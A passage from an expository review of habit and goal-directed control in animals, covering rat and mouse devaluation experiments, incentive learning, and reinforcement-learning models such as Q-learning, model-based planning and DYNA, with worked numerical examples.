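The first interventions came before training. In the Cardiff experiment with two cages, some rats had damage to the infralimbic cortex, a small region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Devaluation reduced their pressing on both levers, including the one that had delivered 500 rewards. Rats with damage to the neighbouring prelimbic cortex were insensitive to devaluation even after only 50 rewards. All the rats had learned to press at about the same speed, so the difference was not visible during training.

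Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged part of the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning and movement. They then trained the rats on interval schedules and paired the sugar with illness. Rats with and without damage cut their sugar consumption by similar amounts, but only those with damage to the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, pressed the lever less. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the inner part kept pressing, so the effect depended on which part of the striatum was damaged.

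In both experiments the damage may have prevented a habit from forming. If so, they can't show whether rats still know what the lever does after a habit has formed. Coutureau and Killcross (2003), in *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats*, avoided this problem by training the rats until pressing was a habit, then temporarily switching off the infralimbic cortex. Pressing again depended on the value of the food. The test delivered no food, so the rats had no chance to relearn what the lever did.

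Manusky and colleagues did the same for the dorsolateral striatum. They used a virus to give cells there a receptor that silences them when a particular drug is present, and gave the drug only before the tests, so the region worked normally throughout training. Overtrained mice with the receptor pressed less after drinking their usual flavour than after drinking the other, while overtrained mice without the receptor did not. A general slowing of movement cannot explain this difference, because each mouse received the drug on both of the days compared. The treated mice also pressed less than the untreated ones when pressing postponed the drink.

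The infralimbic cortex looks like part of a mechanism for selecting between goal-directed and habitual control, and is probably not where habits are stored, because switching it off can shift behaviour in either direction. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) found that its activity in mice carried information about outcomes during goal-directed actions but not during habits. When they silenced it at the moment of each habitual press, the mice again adjusted to a change in what pressing produced. A University of Vermont thesis, *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, reports the opposite effect. Rats had learned a response that was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another, and switching off the region turned the goal-directed response into a habit.

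An unexpected outcome can restore goal-directed control without surgery. Mark Bouton and colleagues gave rats extended training on an interval schedule with either grain or sugar pellets, then gave half of them a single session in which the lever delivered the other kind. They then made the rats averse to the original food. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* reports that this devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats that had received the unexpected pellets. Bouton's group had predicted this from a theory that animals stop attending to whatever reliably predicts an outcome and start again when the outcome is unexpected.

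In that experiment's surprise session, the lever did not deliver the original food, so the rats learned nothing new about how to get it. When they later held back because that food had become disgusting, they were presumably using what they remembered from before the habit formed. An aversion that spread from one kind of pellet to the other could produce a similar result, but it would not explain why some rats and mice regained their sensitivity to devaluation when experimenters silenced part of the brain.

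These recoveries are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Dickinson's 1985 explanation, in which an overtrained rat loses its knowledge of what the lever does because it has stopped experiencing the connection. If that knowledge were gone, silencing cells could not restore it. A weaker version is still possible, in which steady pressing leaves the knowledge intact but reduces its influence.

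Unlike the baker who had not heard about the price of flour, an overtrained rat has the information it needs. It knows that the food has become disgusting and still knows, somewhere, that pressing the lever produces that food, but it does not combine these facts while the habit controls its behavior. It is more like the driver who takes the turning for his old address while talking to a friend, though he could have said at any moment where he now lived. The brain experiments do not show whether the dorsolateral striatum contributes an outdated estimate of reward, a bare link from lever to movement, or a desire to press for its own sake, because silencing the region would remove any of them.

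## How animals learn that an outcome has lost its worth, from 1988

Beginning in 1988, Dickinson and his colleagues found that a rat often has to eat or drink something while in its new condition before its actions reflect what that thing is now worth. They called this incentive learning. Until it happens, a goal-directed rat may know which food a lever brings and still work for that food when it no longer has any use for it.

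The psychologist Edward Tolman had made a similar claim in 1949. He described rats that had learned the way to water in a maze while thirsty. When they were hungry instead, they kept going to the water and ignored the place with food. Once they had eaten there while hungry, they went there whenever they were hungry again.

### What a drink is worth to a thirsty rat

Dickinson and G. R. Dawson published the first of the modern experiments in 1988 and 1989. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for a sugar solution and the other for food pellets. Dickinson and Dawson then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without delivering either reward. The rats favoured the action that had produced the sugar solution only if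 they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty, even though a drink is more useful to a thirsty animal than dry pellets.

Shipley and Colwill found in 1996 that rats switched immediately, without this experience, when the sugar solution was weaker. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that a weak solution tastes much like water. The rats had drunk water when thirsty all their lives, so they already knew what such a drink was worth.

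In 1992 Balleine found the same pattern with hunger alone. He trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then let some of them eat freely before the test. Of the rats that were now full, those that had previously eaten the pellets while full pressed less than hungry rats, while those that had eaten them only when hungry pressed as fast as if they were still hungry. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) describes his reverse experiment, in which rats learned to press for a new food while full. Hunger made them press faster only if they had already eaten that food while hungry.

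Lopez and colleagues then tested the effect of thirst. Before their rats had seen a lever, half of them drank a flavoured solution while thirsty and half drank it after plenty of water. All of them later learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. Some then had free access to water before a test in which pressing delivered nothing.

| Condition when the rats first drank the solution | Condition at the test | Presses at the test, as a share of those in the last training session |
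|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Only the last group differed reliably from the others. Each group had eight rats, so the high figure in the third row may be chance, but those rats showed no sign of having less use for a drink. When the lever delivered the solution again, both groups that were not thirsty pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their earlier rates, so the solution really was worth less to them.

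The rats in the last row learned how little the solution was worth on a full supply of water before they had a lever to press, so this lesson could not have changed a stored value for pressing. They must have learned about the solution itself and connected that knowledge with the lever later. In a further experiment, each rat had drunk one solution while thirsty and another while not thirsty, and then learned a separate action for each. When tested without thirst, the rats cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had previously drunk while not thirsty, whereas sluggishness would have reduced both actions.

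Dickinson and Balleine concluded that a goal-directed action depends on learning both what the action produces and how much that outcome is worth in a particular state of the body. One can picture the learned values as a list in which "sugar drink when thirsty" might have a value of 10 and "sugar drink when not thirsty" has no entry yet. A rat with this list still uses the value of 10 when it isn't thirsty, so it keeps pressing.

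In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) found evidence that the brain stores a record of what a food is worth. They damaged a region of rats' brains that deals with taste. The rats still learned to press levers and pull chains normally, but filling up on a food had less effect than usual on the action that earned it. This happened only when the test delivered no food, which suggests that the rats could judge the food's worth when they ate it but had trouble remembering it.

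### Illness and the second taste

In the 1981 experiments by Adams and Dickinson, rats repeatedly ate sugar and then fell ill. From the second time on, they were tasting a food that had already made them ill, so nobody could tell whether they would have learned that the sugar had lost its worth without tasting it again.

In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson therefore paired sugar with illness only once. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain the reasoning in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. If the rats learned that sugar signalled coming illness, a single effective pairing should make them press the lever less. John Garcia's theory suggested that it would not, because illness leaves a hidden link between a taste and feeling sick, and the animal discovers that the food has become disgusting only when it next tastes it.

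The results supported Garcia. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then had an injection that made them ill. Before the final test, some drank the solution again, away from the lever. Only these rats pressed less in the test. The others had also had the experience needed to develop an aversion, but it did not yet affect their pressing.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He began to feel queasy only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth.

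He was looking for watermelon because he expected to enjoy it, and presumably he would have gone somewhere else if the stalls had moved, so his search was neither a habit nor the pursuit of a new final end. He was wrong about how much he would enjoy the watermelon, but he did want it that morning. Someone can really want an outcome because they are mistaken about its worth.

This makes it harder to interpret a devaluation test. A rat that has not tasted the food since its illness may press at full speed, and so meet the technical definition of a habit, even though it is pressing to get the food. An experimenter can tell the difference by letting the rat taste the food away from the lever and then testing it again in extinction. The rat should press less only if its pressing is goal-directed. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental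 training* that a drop in hunger made no detectable difference to pressing unless rats had eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. They also found that the size of this effect depended on how much training the rats had received, as one would expect if habits had taken over some of the pressing.

### Pressing the lever and opening the food tray

The Cambridge rats had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the tray where the food or drink arrived. If a rat had been ill but had not tasted the sugar again, it pressed the lever as much as before but pushed the panel less.

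Balleine saw this with hunger too. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing when full, but they rarely visited the food tray. Rats that had learned while full and were now hungry pressed slowly but visited the tray often. The same rat could therefore act as though the food were worth having when it was at the lever but not when it was at the tray. As with the overtrained Cardiff rats, a failure to notice the change cannot explain their lever pressing.

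Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, proposed that hunger and thirst affect actions through both incentive learning and a Pavlovian process. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event signals another, whatever the animal itself does. The sight of the panel, for example, signals that food is moments away. How strongly such a signal attracts the animal can change with its hunger or thirst, without the animal tasting the food again.

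Pushing a panel and pressing a lever are different movements, and the panel may smell of food. Balleine and colleagues dealt with both problems in the 2005 paper by using the lever and the chain as the two steps and leaving the tray open. Half of their 16 rats had to press the lever and then pull the chain, and the others did the reverse. The rats learned to do this for water, then had one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution. Immediately after that session, the experimenters gave eight rats an injection that made them ill. They gave the other eight the same injection six hours later, when the rats would no longer connect the illness with the sugar.

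In the next day's extinction test, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment all the rats fell ill, and half of them then drank the sugar solution again. Drinking it again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second. How close an action is to the food therefore seems to matter more than which movement it involves.

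### Rescorla's contrary results

Robert Rescorla reported experiments in 1992 and 1994 that challenged the idea that rats must taste a reward a second time to learn that it has lost its worth. Hungry rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar solution. He paired one reward with illness once and did not let the rats taste it again. In extinction, when neither action earned a reward, they still cut back on the action that had earned the one paired with illness.

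Balleine and colleagues pointed out that Rescorla's rats did not have to push a panel to reach the food. Pressing the lever or pulling the chain was their last action before the reward, so one would expect hunger to affect these actions as it had affected panel pushing at Cambridge. They had already tested this explanation, reporting in 1995 that changes in hunger affected lever pressing directly when they took the panel away.

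The reply is convincing within its limits, but it narrows the original claim. Balleine and Dickinson had concluded that incentive learning was necessary for devaluation to affect a learned action. After Rescorla's work, they could claim this only for actions some way from the reward. A flap on a food tray was apparently enough to make the difference, but the theory gives no way to predict how far from the reward an action must be.

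### The salt experiment

An experiment on salt produced a much larger change without the rats tasting the salt again. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained rats with levers that they did not need to press. One lever slid out of a wall with a sound, and then water about three times as salty as the sea squirted straight into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite side came before a squirt of sugar solution. The rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

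The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The rats had never experienced such a shortage. When the salt lever next appeared, they went straight to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, although no salt came. They engaged with it more than ten times as much as they had during training, and nearly as much as with the sugar lever. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they went on ignoring a third lever that had never signalled anything.

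Cached values cannot explain this. Everything that had followed the salt lever was unpleasant, so a rat that stored only a total value for the lever would have kept avoiding it. Incentive learning cannot explain it either, because the rats had only ever found strong salt disgusting. They must have expected salt specifically when they saw the lever, and their need for salt must have made that expectation attractive.

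Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, illustrate the problem with a formula that Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2009. In one version, the pull of a cue is

κr + γV

where r is the learned worth of the outcome that comes next, κ is a factor that depends on the state of the body, V is the cached value of whatever follows, and γ discounts it for being later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the salty squirt has a worth of minus 4 and nothing else follows. In a normal rat κ is 1 and the lever's pull is minus 4. If a shortage of salt changes κ to minus 1, the pull becomes plus 4.

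The arithmetic is easy, but a model-free learner cannot do it. If it applied the new κ to everything, it would flee from the sugar lever. It has to know which lever brings salt and separate the worth of the salt from the worth of whatever comes later, but a cached total contains neither piece of information. Dayan and Berridge conclude that reactions to cues can be model-based, although researchers had usually treated them as model-free. They admit that nobody has fully worked out how the brain does the calculation. It may not need much brain circuitry, since rats without a cortex can still change how they respond to salt cues when they need salt.

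### Why some values update at once

A need for salt immediately changed how rats responded to the lever, yet rats that weren't thirsty kept pressing for a drink. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the brain values outcomes differently for actions and for cues. When a rat considers an action, it may rely on an outdated memory of how the outcome tasted. When a cue signals an outcome, the state of the body may directly affect the outcome's value. Some evidence from drugs supports this distinction. Blocking dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, makes cues less motivating but leaves incentive learning intact.

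They also discuss a 2005 proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan that a rat's planning system registers that the outcome has changed in value, but the new condition makes its estimate of the change uncertain. The habit system does not register the change, so its estimate remains certain, and it controls behaviour until another taste resolves the planning system's uncertainty. This explanation is simple because it needs only one store of knowledge. But cached values are least reliable early in training, and some of the rats that needed a second taste had worked for sugar in only a single session, so one would not expect habit to control their behaviour yet.

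Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain produces motivation, gives timing a larger role. He suggests that the brain learns from experience to predict how well things are going in general, and that this prediction can extend far into the future. The brain also makes many narrower predictions, such as that salt or nausea is coming, but these fade quickly if even a few seconds or steps come before the outcome. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to the narrower predictions according to what the body needs, so expected salt can become attractive the first time an animal is short of it.

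In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived just as the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson's rats had to press a lever, walk to the tray and open a flap. Byrnes's account therefore explains both results. It also explains why pushing the panel changed before pressing the lever, and why Dickinson felt queasy only when he reached the watermelon stalls.

An experiment that Dickinson and Nicholas reported in 1983 is probably only an apparent counterexample. Rats that were suddenly short of salt pressed a lever more, although they had never drunk salt water in that condition and had to walk to the place where it used to arrive. But they pressed just as much if the lever had produced plain water and the salt water had come free. Byrnes infers that the cage had become a signal of salt and made the rats generally eager, and that they had not learned anything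 about the lever from their need for salt.

Byrnes recognises that the salt experiment differs from the lever experiments in more than timing. Salt and sugar may work differently. The rats may also have been slightly short of salt at some point while eating slightly salty food, and generalised from that. A useful test would leave several seconds between withdrawing the salt lever and delivering the salt. If the lever then did not become attractive, timing would look like the main cause of the difference. That result would still be consistent with Dayan and Berridge's theory, because they leave open whether their mechanism can work across a delay.

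They also offer a new explanation of how overtrained rats behave. With long training, a rat's idea of the food may lose detail until it expects only "something tasty". They call this defocusing, and compare it to smelling cooking in the street and feeling hungry without knowing what the dish is. An aversion to one food might then leave the vague expectation intact, and the rat would keep pressing to get something tasty.

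Overtrained rats recovered goal-directed control when experimenters silenced part of the brain, so they had not lost their detailed knowledge of the outcome. The defocusing account could still be right if rats keep both a detailed and a vague representation of the outcome, as Dayan and Berridge allow. If so, some of what researchers call habit could be a mistake about an outcome.

### Cues whose food has lost its worth

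The salt lever came immediately before the salt, but responses to cues further from an outcome seem to be slower to change. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that one cue, such as a light, comes before food. The experimenter then presents a second cue, such as a tone, before the light, without any food. The animal starts to respond to the tone, although the tone has never come before food. Dayan and Berridge cite 1975 work by Peter Holland and Rescorla in which devaluing the food weakened the response to the first cue immediately and had less effect on the response to the second.

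A cached value would behave like this, since the tone would have acquired its value from the light while the food was still good. But the usual interpretation is that the tone triggers the response directly, without the rat expecting food. In that case, the tone could make a rat run about without the rat wanting anything.

In 2004, Holland showed that a cue can also keep affecting actions after its food has been devalued. After long training, he devalued a food and then presented its cue while rats could perform the action that used to earn it, though no food came. The cue still made them perform that action more, as it would have before the devaluation, although they put their heads into the food dish less often. Once again, the devaluation changed what rats did near the food but not further away. However, the action was well practiced, so the cue may only have triggered a habit.

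A cue that has predicted reward can become a conditioned reinforcer, meaning that it can itself train a new action. In the usual test, an experimenter pairs a light with food and later gives the rat a new lever that turns on the light but never delivers food. If the rat learns to press this lever, and prefers it to one that does not turn on the light, the light must be acting as a reward. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, found that this learning resists devaluation of the food.

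Pressing the new lever is better evidence of wanting than persisting in an old habit, just as buying a boat would be for Allport's banker. An old action may continue only because nothing has happened to change it. The new lever has never produced food, so the rat cannot be repeating a movement that food once strengthened. The light must still have some power of its own during the test, after the food has lost its worth.

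An experimenter would still have to rule out incentive learning. A rat that had not tasted the food since falling ill might work for the light because it reminded the rat of a food it still thought was good, much like Dickinson on his way to the watermelon stalls. If the rat had tasted the food again and refused it, but still worked for the light, the light would have to have acquired a value and kept it.

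Even then, the light might strengthen pressing as Thorndike thought food did, by building a new link between the lever and the movement. The rat would have learned something new, but it would not be pressing in order to see the light. An experimenter could test this by teaching the rat, away from the lever, that the light now comes before something unpleasant, and then letting it press the lever with the light disconnected. A rat that had been pressing to get the light should press less.

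Passing that test would show that the rat wants the light, but it might want the light only because of an outdated estimate of what the light leads to. That estimate should fall each time the light appears without food. If the rat were still learning new ways to turn on the light after thousands of such trials, its behavior would be much harder to explain by an outdated estimate.

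## The cached-value account of habits of 2005, and accounts without values

An outdated estimate should disappear as evidence against it builds up, at a rate that depends on how the animal stores and corrects it. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, published in 2005 by Daw, Niv and Dayan, gave an account of habits exact enough to calculate that rate. They proposed that the brain has two controllers, one that looks up cached values and one that plans, and that it relies on whichever has the less uncertain estimate. Some later researchers doubt that the two controllers compete in this way, and others doubt that habits involve values at all.

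### Storing a value or working it out

Both controllers estimate the same quantity, Q(s, a), which is the total reward a learner can expect after taking action a in state s. A state is a situation, such as standing in front of a lever. One simple way to learn a cached value is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The arrow means that the learner replaces its old value with the result on the right. After taking action a, the learner receives a reward r and reaches a new state, s′. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest cached value among the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The square brackets contain the prediction error, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error that the learner adds to its old value.

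A model-based learner calculates the value when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the current worth of the action's immediate outcome, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum Σ covers every state that might follow. To find max Q(s′, a′), the learner repeats the calculation for the next state and then for the one after that, so the possibilities branch like a tree. With two actions available at each step, looking ten steps ahead means comparing 1,024 sequences. The learner can save effort by ignoring some branches, but it may then miss a reward or a danger.

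Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide the planner's model into three parts: which state follows each action, what outcome the animal gets there, and how much that outcome is worth. Reinforcement learning researchers usually merge the last two into a single reward. They are kept separate here because hunger changes how much a pellet is worth but not where pellets come from.

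### A worked example

Suppose a rat can either press a lever or groom. Pressing brings food, and the rat's only next action is to eat it. The food is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. After long training, eating has a cached value of 1, and pressing, which comes one step earlier, has a cached value of 0.9. Grooming is worth 0.2.

The experimenter now makes the food disgusting while the rat is away from the lever, and the food's value falls to −0.5. A model-based rat multiplies −0.5 by 0.9, gets −0.45 as the value of pressing, and grooms instead. If it could leave the food uneaten, pressing would be worth 0, which is still less than grooming. A model-free rat presses, because its cached value for pressing is still 0.9.

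In the extinction test, a press brings no reward, either immediately or later, so the first prediction error is −0.9 and the cached value falls by a tenth, to 0.81. Each further press takes away a tenth of what is left, so the value is 0.53 after five presses and 0.31 after ten. After 15 presses it is 0.19, and the rat starts grooming. A model-free rat that still likes the food does the same, because the calculation doesn't use the food's current value. In *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018) make the general point that model-free learners slow down in extinction only because the reward has stopped.

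A lower learning rate would make both rats press for longer, but the test measures the difference between them, which would still be zero.

### How a change in value travels backwards

Suppose the experimenter reconnects the lever, so that pressing delivers the disgusting food. When the model-free rat first presses and reaches the food, the cached value of eating is still 1. Its discounted value is 0.9, which matches the value of pressing, so the value of pressing doesn't change. The rat then eats, and the value of eating falls to 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5 − 1), which is 0.85. On the second press, the discounted value of eating is 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765, so the value of pressing finally falls, to 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.765 − 0.9), which is 0.8865.

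At this rate the rat takes 18 presses to stop pressing the lever, three more than when the lever delivered nothing, because the disconnected lever gives an immediate zero, whereas the working lever leads to food whose cached value is still falling. Real rats are much quicker. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, report that even overtrained rats rapidly stop pressing once the lever delivers the devalued food, and that damage to the brain's goal-directed network makes them persist. An overtrained rat therefore seems to retain a planner that can take over when a press has a bad result.

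Tasting the devalued food in another cage would not make a model-free rat press less in extinction, because pressing during extinction never leads to eating, so the food's lower value never reaches the cached value of pressing. The second taste that Balleine and Dickinson gave their rats could therefore reduce only goal-directed pressing.

Daw and colleagues use the term bootstrapping for learning from the cached value of the next state instead of waiting for the eventual reward. Bootstrapping lets a learner acquire long sequences of actions one step at a time. It also means that an outdated value can train an action the learner has never performed before.

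Suppose a light used to come one step before the food and has a cached value of 0.9. The food then becomes disgusting, but the light's value doesn't change. The rat now finds a new lever that turns on the light but never delivers food. The result of the first press is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so the value of pressing rises from 0 to 0.081. If the rat happens to press a few more times, the value of pressing exceeds that of grooming at the fourth press and reaches 0.31 at the ninth.

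Meanwhile the light has been losing a tenth of its value each time it appears without food. The value of pressing therefore starts to fall too, and drops below that of grooming after 22 presses. A store of cached values would produce Parkinson's finding that rats will learn to work for a light after the food paired with it has been devalued, although the learning should be temporary.

### Control by the less uncertain estimate

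An animal with both a planner and a cache needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Daw and colleagues suggest that each controller tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, and that the brain uses the less uncertain estimate. By uncertainty they mean ignorance rather than risk. An animal that has pressed a lever thousands of times and got food half the time knows very accurately what the lever is worth, even though it can't predict whether the next press will bring food.

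Early in training, the planner's estimates are less uncertain because it makes better use of each experience. When the rat in the example gets its first pellet, the cached value of eating rises from 0 to 0.1, but the cached value of pressing stays at 0. After the second pellet, the value of pressing is still only 0.009. A planner that has learned that the lever produces a pellet and that the pellet is good can combine the two facts immediately. In the simulations by Daw and colleagues, the planner's estimates were more certain early on even though both controllers started out equally uncertain.

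Later the cache catches up in accuracy, and the planner has a disadvantage that more experience doesn't remove. Daw and colleagues assume that each step of looking ahead adds some error, as in mental arithmetic, while reading a cached value adds almost none. They also assume that the world can change without warning, so old experience gradually becomes less relevant and neither controller ever becomes perfectly certain. This affects the cache more, because it needs more experience to reach the same accuracy.

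Some invented figures show how these assumptions can produce a habit. In this example, the cache's uncertainty is 1,000 divided by the number of rewards earned, plus a constant 15. The planner's uncertainty is 200 divided by the number of rewards earned, plus 10 for each step it looks ahead. Opening the food tray is one step from eating, and pressing the lever is two.

| Action | Rewards earned | Uncertainty of the cache | Uncertainty of the planner | Controller used |
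|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the lever | 100 | 25 | 22 | Planner |
| Pressing the lever | 500 | 17 | 20.4 | Cache |
| Opening the tray | 100 | 25 | 12 | Planner |
| Opening the tray | 500 | 17 | 10.4 | Planner |

With these figures, control of the lever passes to the cache after 160 rewards. The rat then presses for devalued food but still does not open the tray, like the overtrained rats at Cardiff. The more detailed simulations gave the same pattern. When Daw and colleagues simulated two actions that earned two foods, the planner kept control even after long training, because the rat's experience was spread over more states, which impaired the cache more than the planner. The account also fits the lesion experiments, because an animal that has lost its cache to damage has to rely on its planner however long it has trained.

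The account brings together the amount of training, the number of rewards and the distance from the food. But the effect of overtraining depends heavily on how much error the account assumes in planning. If looking two steps ahead introduced no error, the planner would stay ahead indefinitely because it uses experience better, and no habit would form. It isn't obvious that a rat finds two steps difficult. Daw and colleagues wanted to explain the general pattern and did not try to fit the numbers. They also warn that the evidence about trays is thin, since the difference in one important experiment was significant only after the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

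Garr's results in rats are a more serious problem. On the schedule with the longer wait, additional training made the rats' pressing goal-directed, whereas increasing confidence in the cache should have made it habitual. Balleine and Dezfouli add that nobody has shown that anything in the brain compares the two controllers. They suggest that habits might prevail merely because a habitual movement can be over before the slower planner has finished. On that view, silencing the dorsolateral striatum restores goal-directed control by giving the planner more time.

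If Daw and colleagues are right, the overtrained rat is mistaken about reward but follows a sensible rule, which is to use the estimate that has generally been more accurate. The rule fails after devaluation because the cached value has not been updated, so its uncertainty stays low.

### Between the cache and the planner

The two controllers might also cooperate. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto consider DYNA, a design Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. DYNA selects actions using only cached values, but between actions its planner replays remembered situations and works out what would follow. DYNA then updates the cached values as though these imagined events had happened. Gershman and colleagues found support for this in four experiments on people.

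A DYNA rat could correct its habit while resting. Suppose the value of eating has already fallen to −0.5. Each imagined press then moves the value of pressing a tenth of the way from its current level, initially 0.9, towards −0.45. After seven imagined presses it is below 0.2, so the rat would groom without pressing first when it next saw the lever. It would pass a devaluation test even though it chooses its actions entirely from cached values, but it might fail the same test if the experimenter gave it less time after the illness. If animals learn this way, an action's cached value stays out of date until they have had time to replay the action.

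A learner can also pass the usual devaluation test without planning if it uses a successor representation, which is a stored prediction of how often each state will follow the present one, with later visits discounted. In the example, the learner would store 0.9 for food as a successor of pressing. It multiplies that number by the food's present worth, so when the worth falls to −0.5, the value of pressing becomes −0.45 at once, as it would for a planner. Unlike a planner, though, it can fail to adjust when the consequences of actions change. If the lever's food starts going into a box that the rat cannot open, a planner that learns this while away from the lever can work out that pressing is useless, but a learner with a successor representation keeps its old prediction until it has pressed again. Sensitivity to devaluation is therefore evidence that an animal stores outcomes separately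 from their worth, but not that it looks ahead step by step.

Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, dispense with the separate controllers. Their simulated animal always looks a fixed number of steps ahead and uses a cached value for everything beyond that. If it looks ahead as far as the meal, the value of pressing in the example is

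0.9 × (worth of the food) + 0.81 × V

where V is the cached value of the state that follows the meal, and 0.81 is the discount for two steps.

Suppose that early in training V is 0.1 higher after pressing and eating than after grooming. Once the food is disgusting, the value of pressing is −0.45 + 0.08, or −0.37, so the animal grooms. If long training has raised the difference to 1, pressing is worth −0.45 + 0.81, or 0.36, and the animal presses. It correctly predicts a disgusting meal, but its old estimate of what comes afterwards outweighs that prediction.

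Okitsu and Sakai trained their simulated animals for between 1 and 40 half-hour sessions, with food available every 30 seconds on average, and then changed the food's worth from 1 to −1. To separate the immediate effect of this change from anything learned during the test, they also ran a version in which all learning stopped after training. In both versions, devaluation had less effect after longer training. The animals quickly learned what followed each action, but their long-term estimates took many sessions to build up, so the cached part gradually gained influence.

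This model needs no arbitrator. It could also account for the experiments in which silencing a brain region restored goal-directed control in rats and mice, if that region helps to supply the long-term estimate. But Okitsu and Sakai show only that a simulation can reproduce the general pattern, and they did not fit the model to individual animals. Like the theory of 2005, their model would need some change to explain why more training made Garr's rats more sensitive to devaluation.

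### Two tests that cached values fail

Devaluation is one of several ways to make an action pointless. In contingency degradation, the experimenter leaves the food as good as before but also delivers it when the animal has not pressed. A goal-directed animal presses less, because it can get food without pressing. Habitual animals tend to keep pressing. According to Pauli and colleagues, a model-free learner should press less too. Free food will often arrive while the rat is grooming, which raises the cached value of grooming. If that value climbs to 0.9, pressing no longer has any advantage.

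In omission training, the animal gets a reward only if it refrains from pressing. Manusky and colleagues found that overtrained mice kept pressing even when each press postponed their drink. A model-free learner should soon press less, because each unrewarded press lowers the value of pressing, while waiting is followed by a drink and becomes more valuable. Pauli and colleagues conclude that model-free learning wrongly predicts a rapid decline in pressing.

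These failures involve learning from the results of an action, which cached values should handle well. An action's cached value does not change when the food is made disgusting in another setting, but it does change when the animal acts and experiences the result. If a habit persists even then, the reason cannot simply be that the animal never experienced the change.

One repair is to assume that animals learn more slowly once their surroundings have been stable for a long time. If the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the cached value would respond ten times more slowly. This assumption can be made to fit almost any degree of persistence, so it is convincing only if researchers can measure the slower learning independently. The other repair that Pauli and colleagues discuss is to assume that repeating an action strengthens it, whether or not it is rewarded. If so, it is reasonable to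 ask whether the habit also needs a cached value.

### Habits as sequences of actions

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine think that a habit is a series of movements that an animal has joined into one unit. In *Habits as action sequences*, Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) contrast this with model-free learning, in which the learner evaluates every action separately. In their account, the learner evaluates the sequence as a whole. Once the goal-directed system has chosen the sequence, the movements follow one another without further evaluation.

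Someone who has given up sugar may decide for a good reason to make tea, then stir in sugar because it is part of her routine. If she had considered that step, she would have left it out. Similarly, a rat that has combined pressing the lever and going to the tray into one unit may start the whole sequence without evaluating the press by itself.

Balleine and Dezfouli support the idea with an experiment on how food prompts actions. Rats learned two actions for two foods in strict alternation, so that earning the first food was always followed by the second action. The experimenters then withheld both foods until the rats stopped responding, and gave them one free piece of the first food. The rats performed the second action, although they should have performed the first if food makes a rat think of how to get more of it. Devaluing the free food did not weaken this effect, so the food signalled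 the next action in the series regardless of its value.

In a related experiment, though, the rats performed the prompted action less vigorously after the food it earned was devalued, so value still mattered later in the process. Balleine and Dezfouli conclude that a stimulus can select an action, after which the goal-directed system evaluates the result and allows or blocks the movement. The two kinds of control would then cooperate on an action instead of competing for it.

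The behavior of the overtrained rats at Cardiff is hard to explain on this account. They kept pressing for food that they no longer wanted but visited the tray less. If pressing and going to the tray had become a single unit, both should have continued. A defender could answer that rats also visit the tray when they have not just pressed, and that only those visits declined. Counting the visits made immediately after a press would test this.

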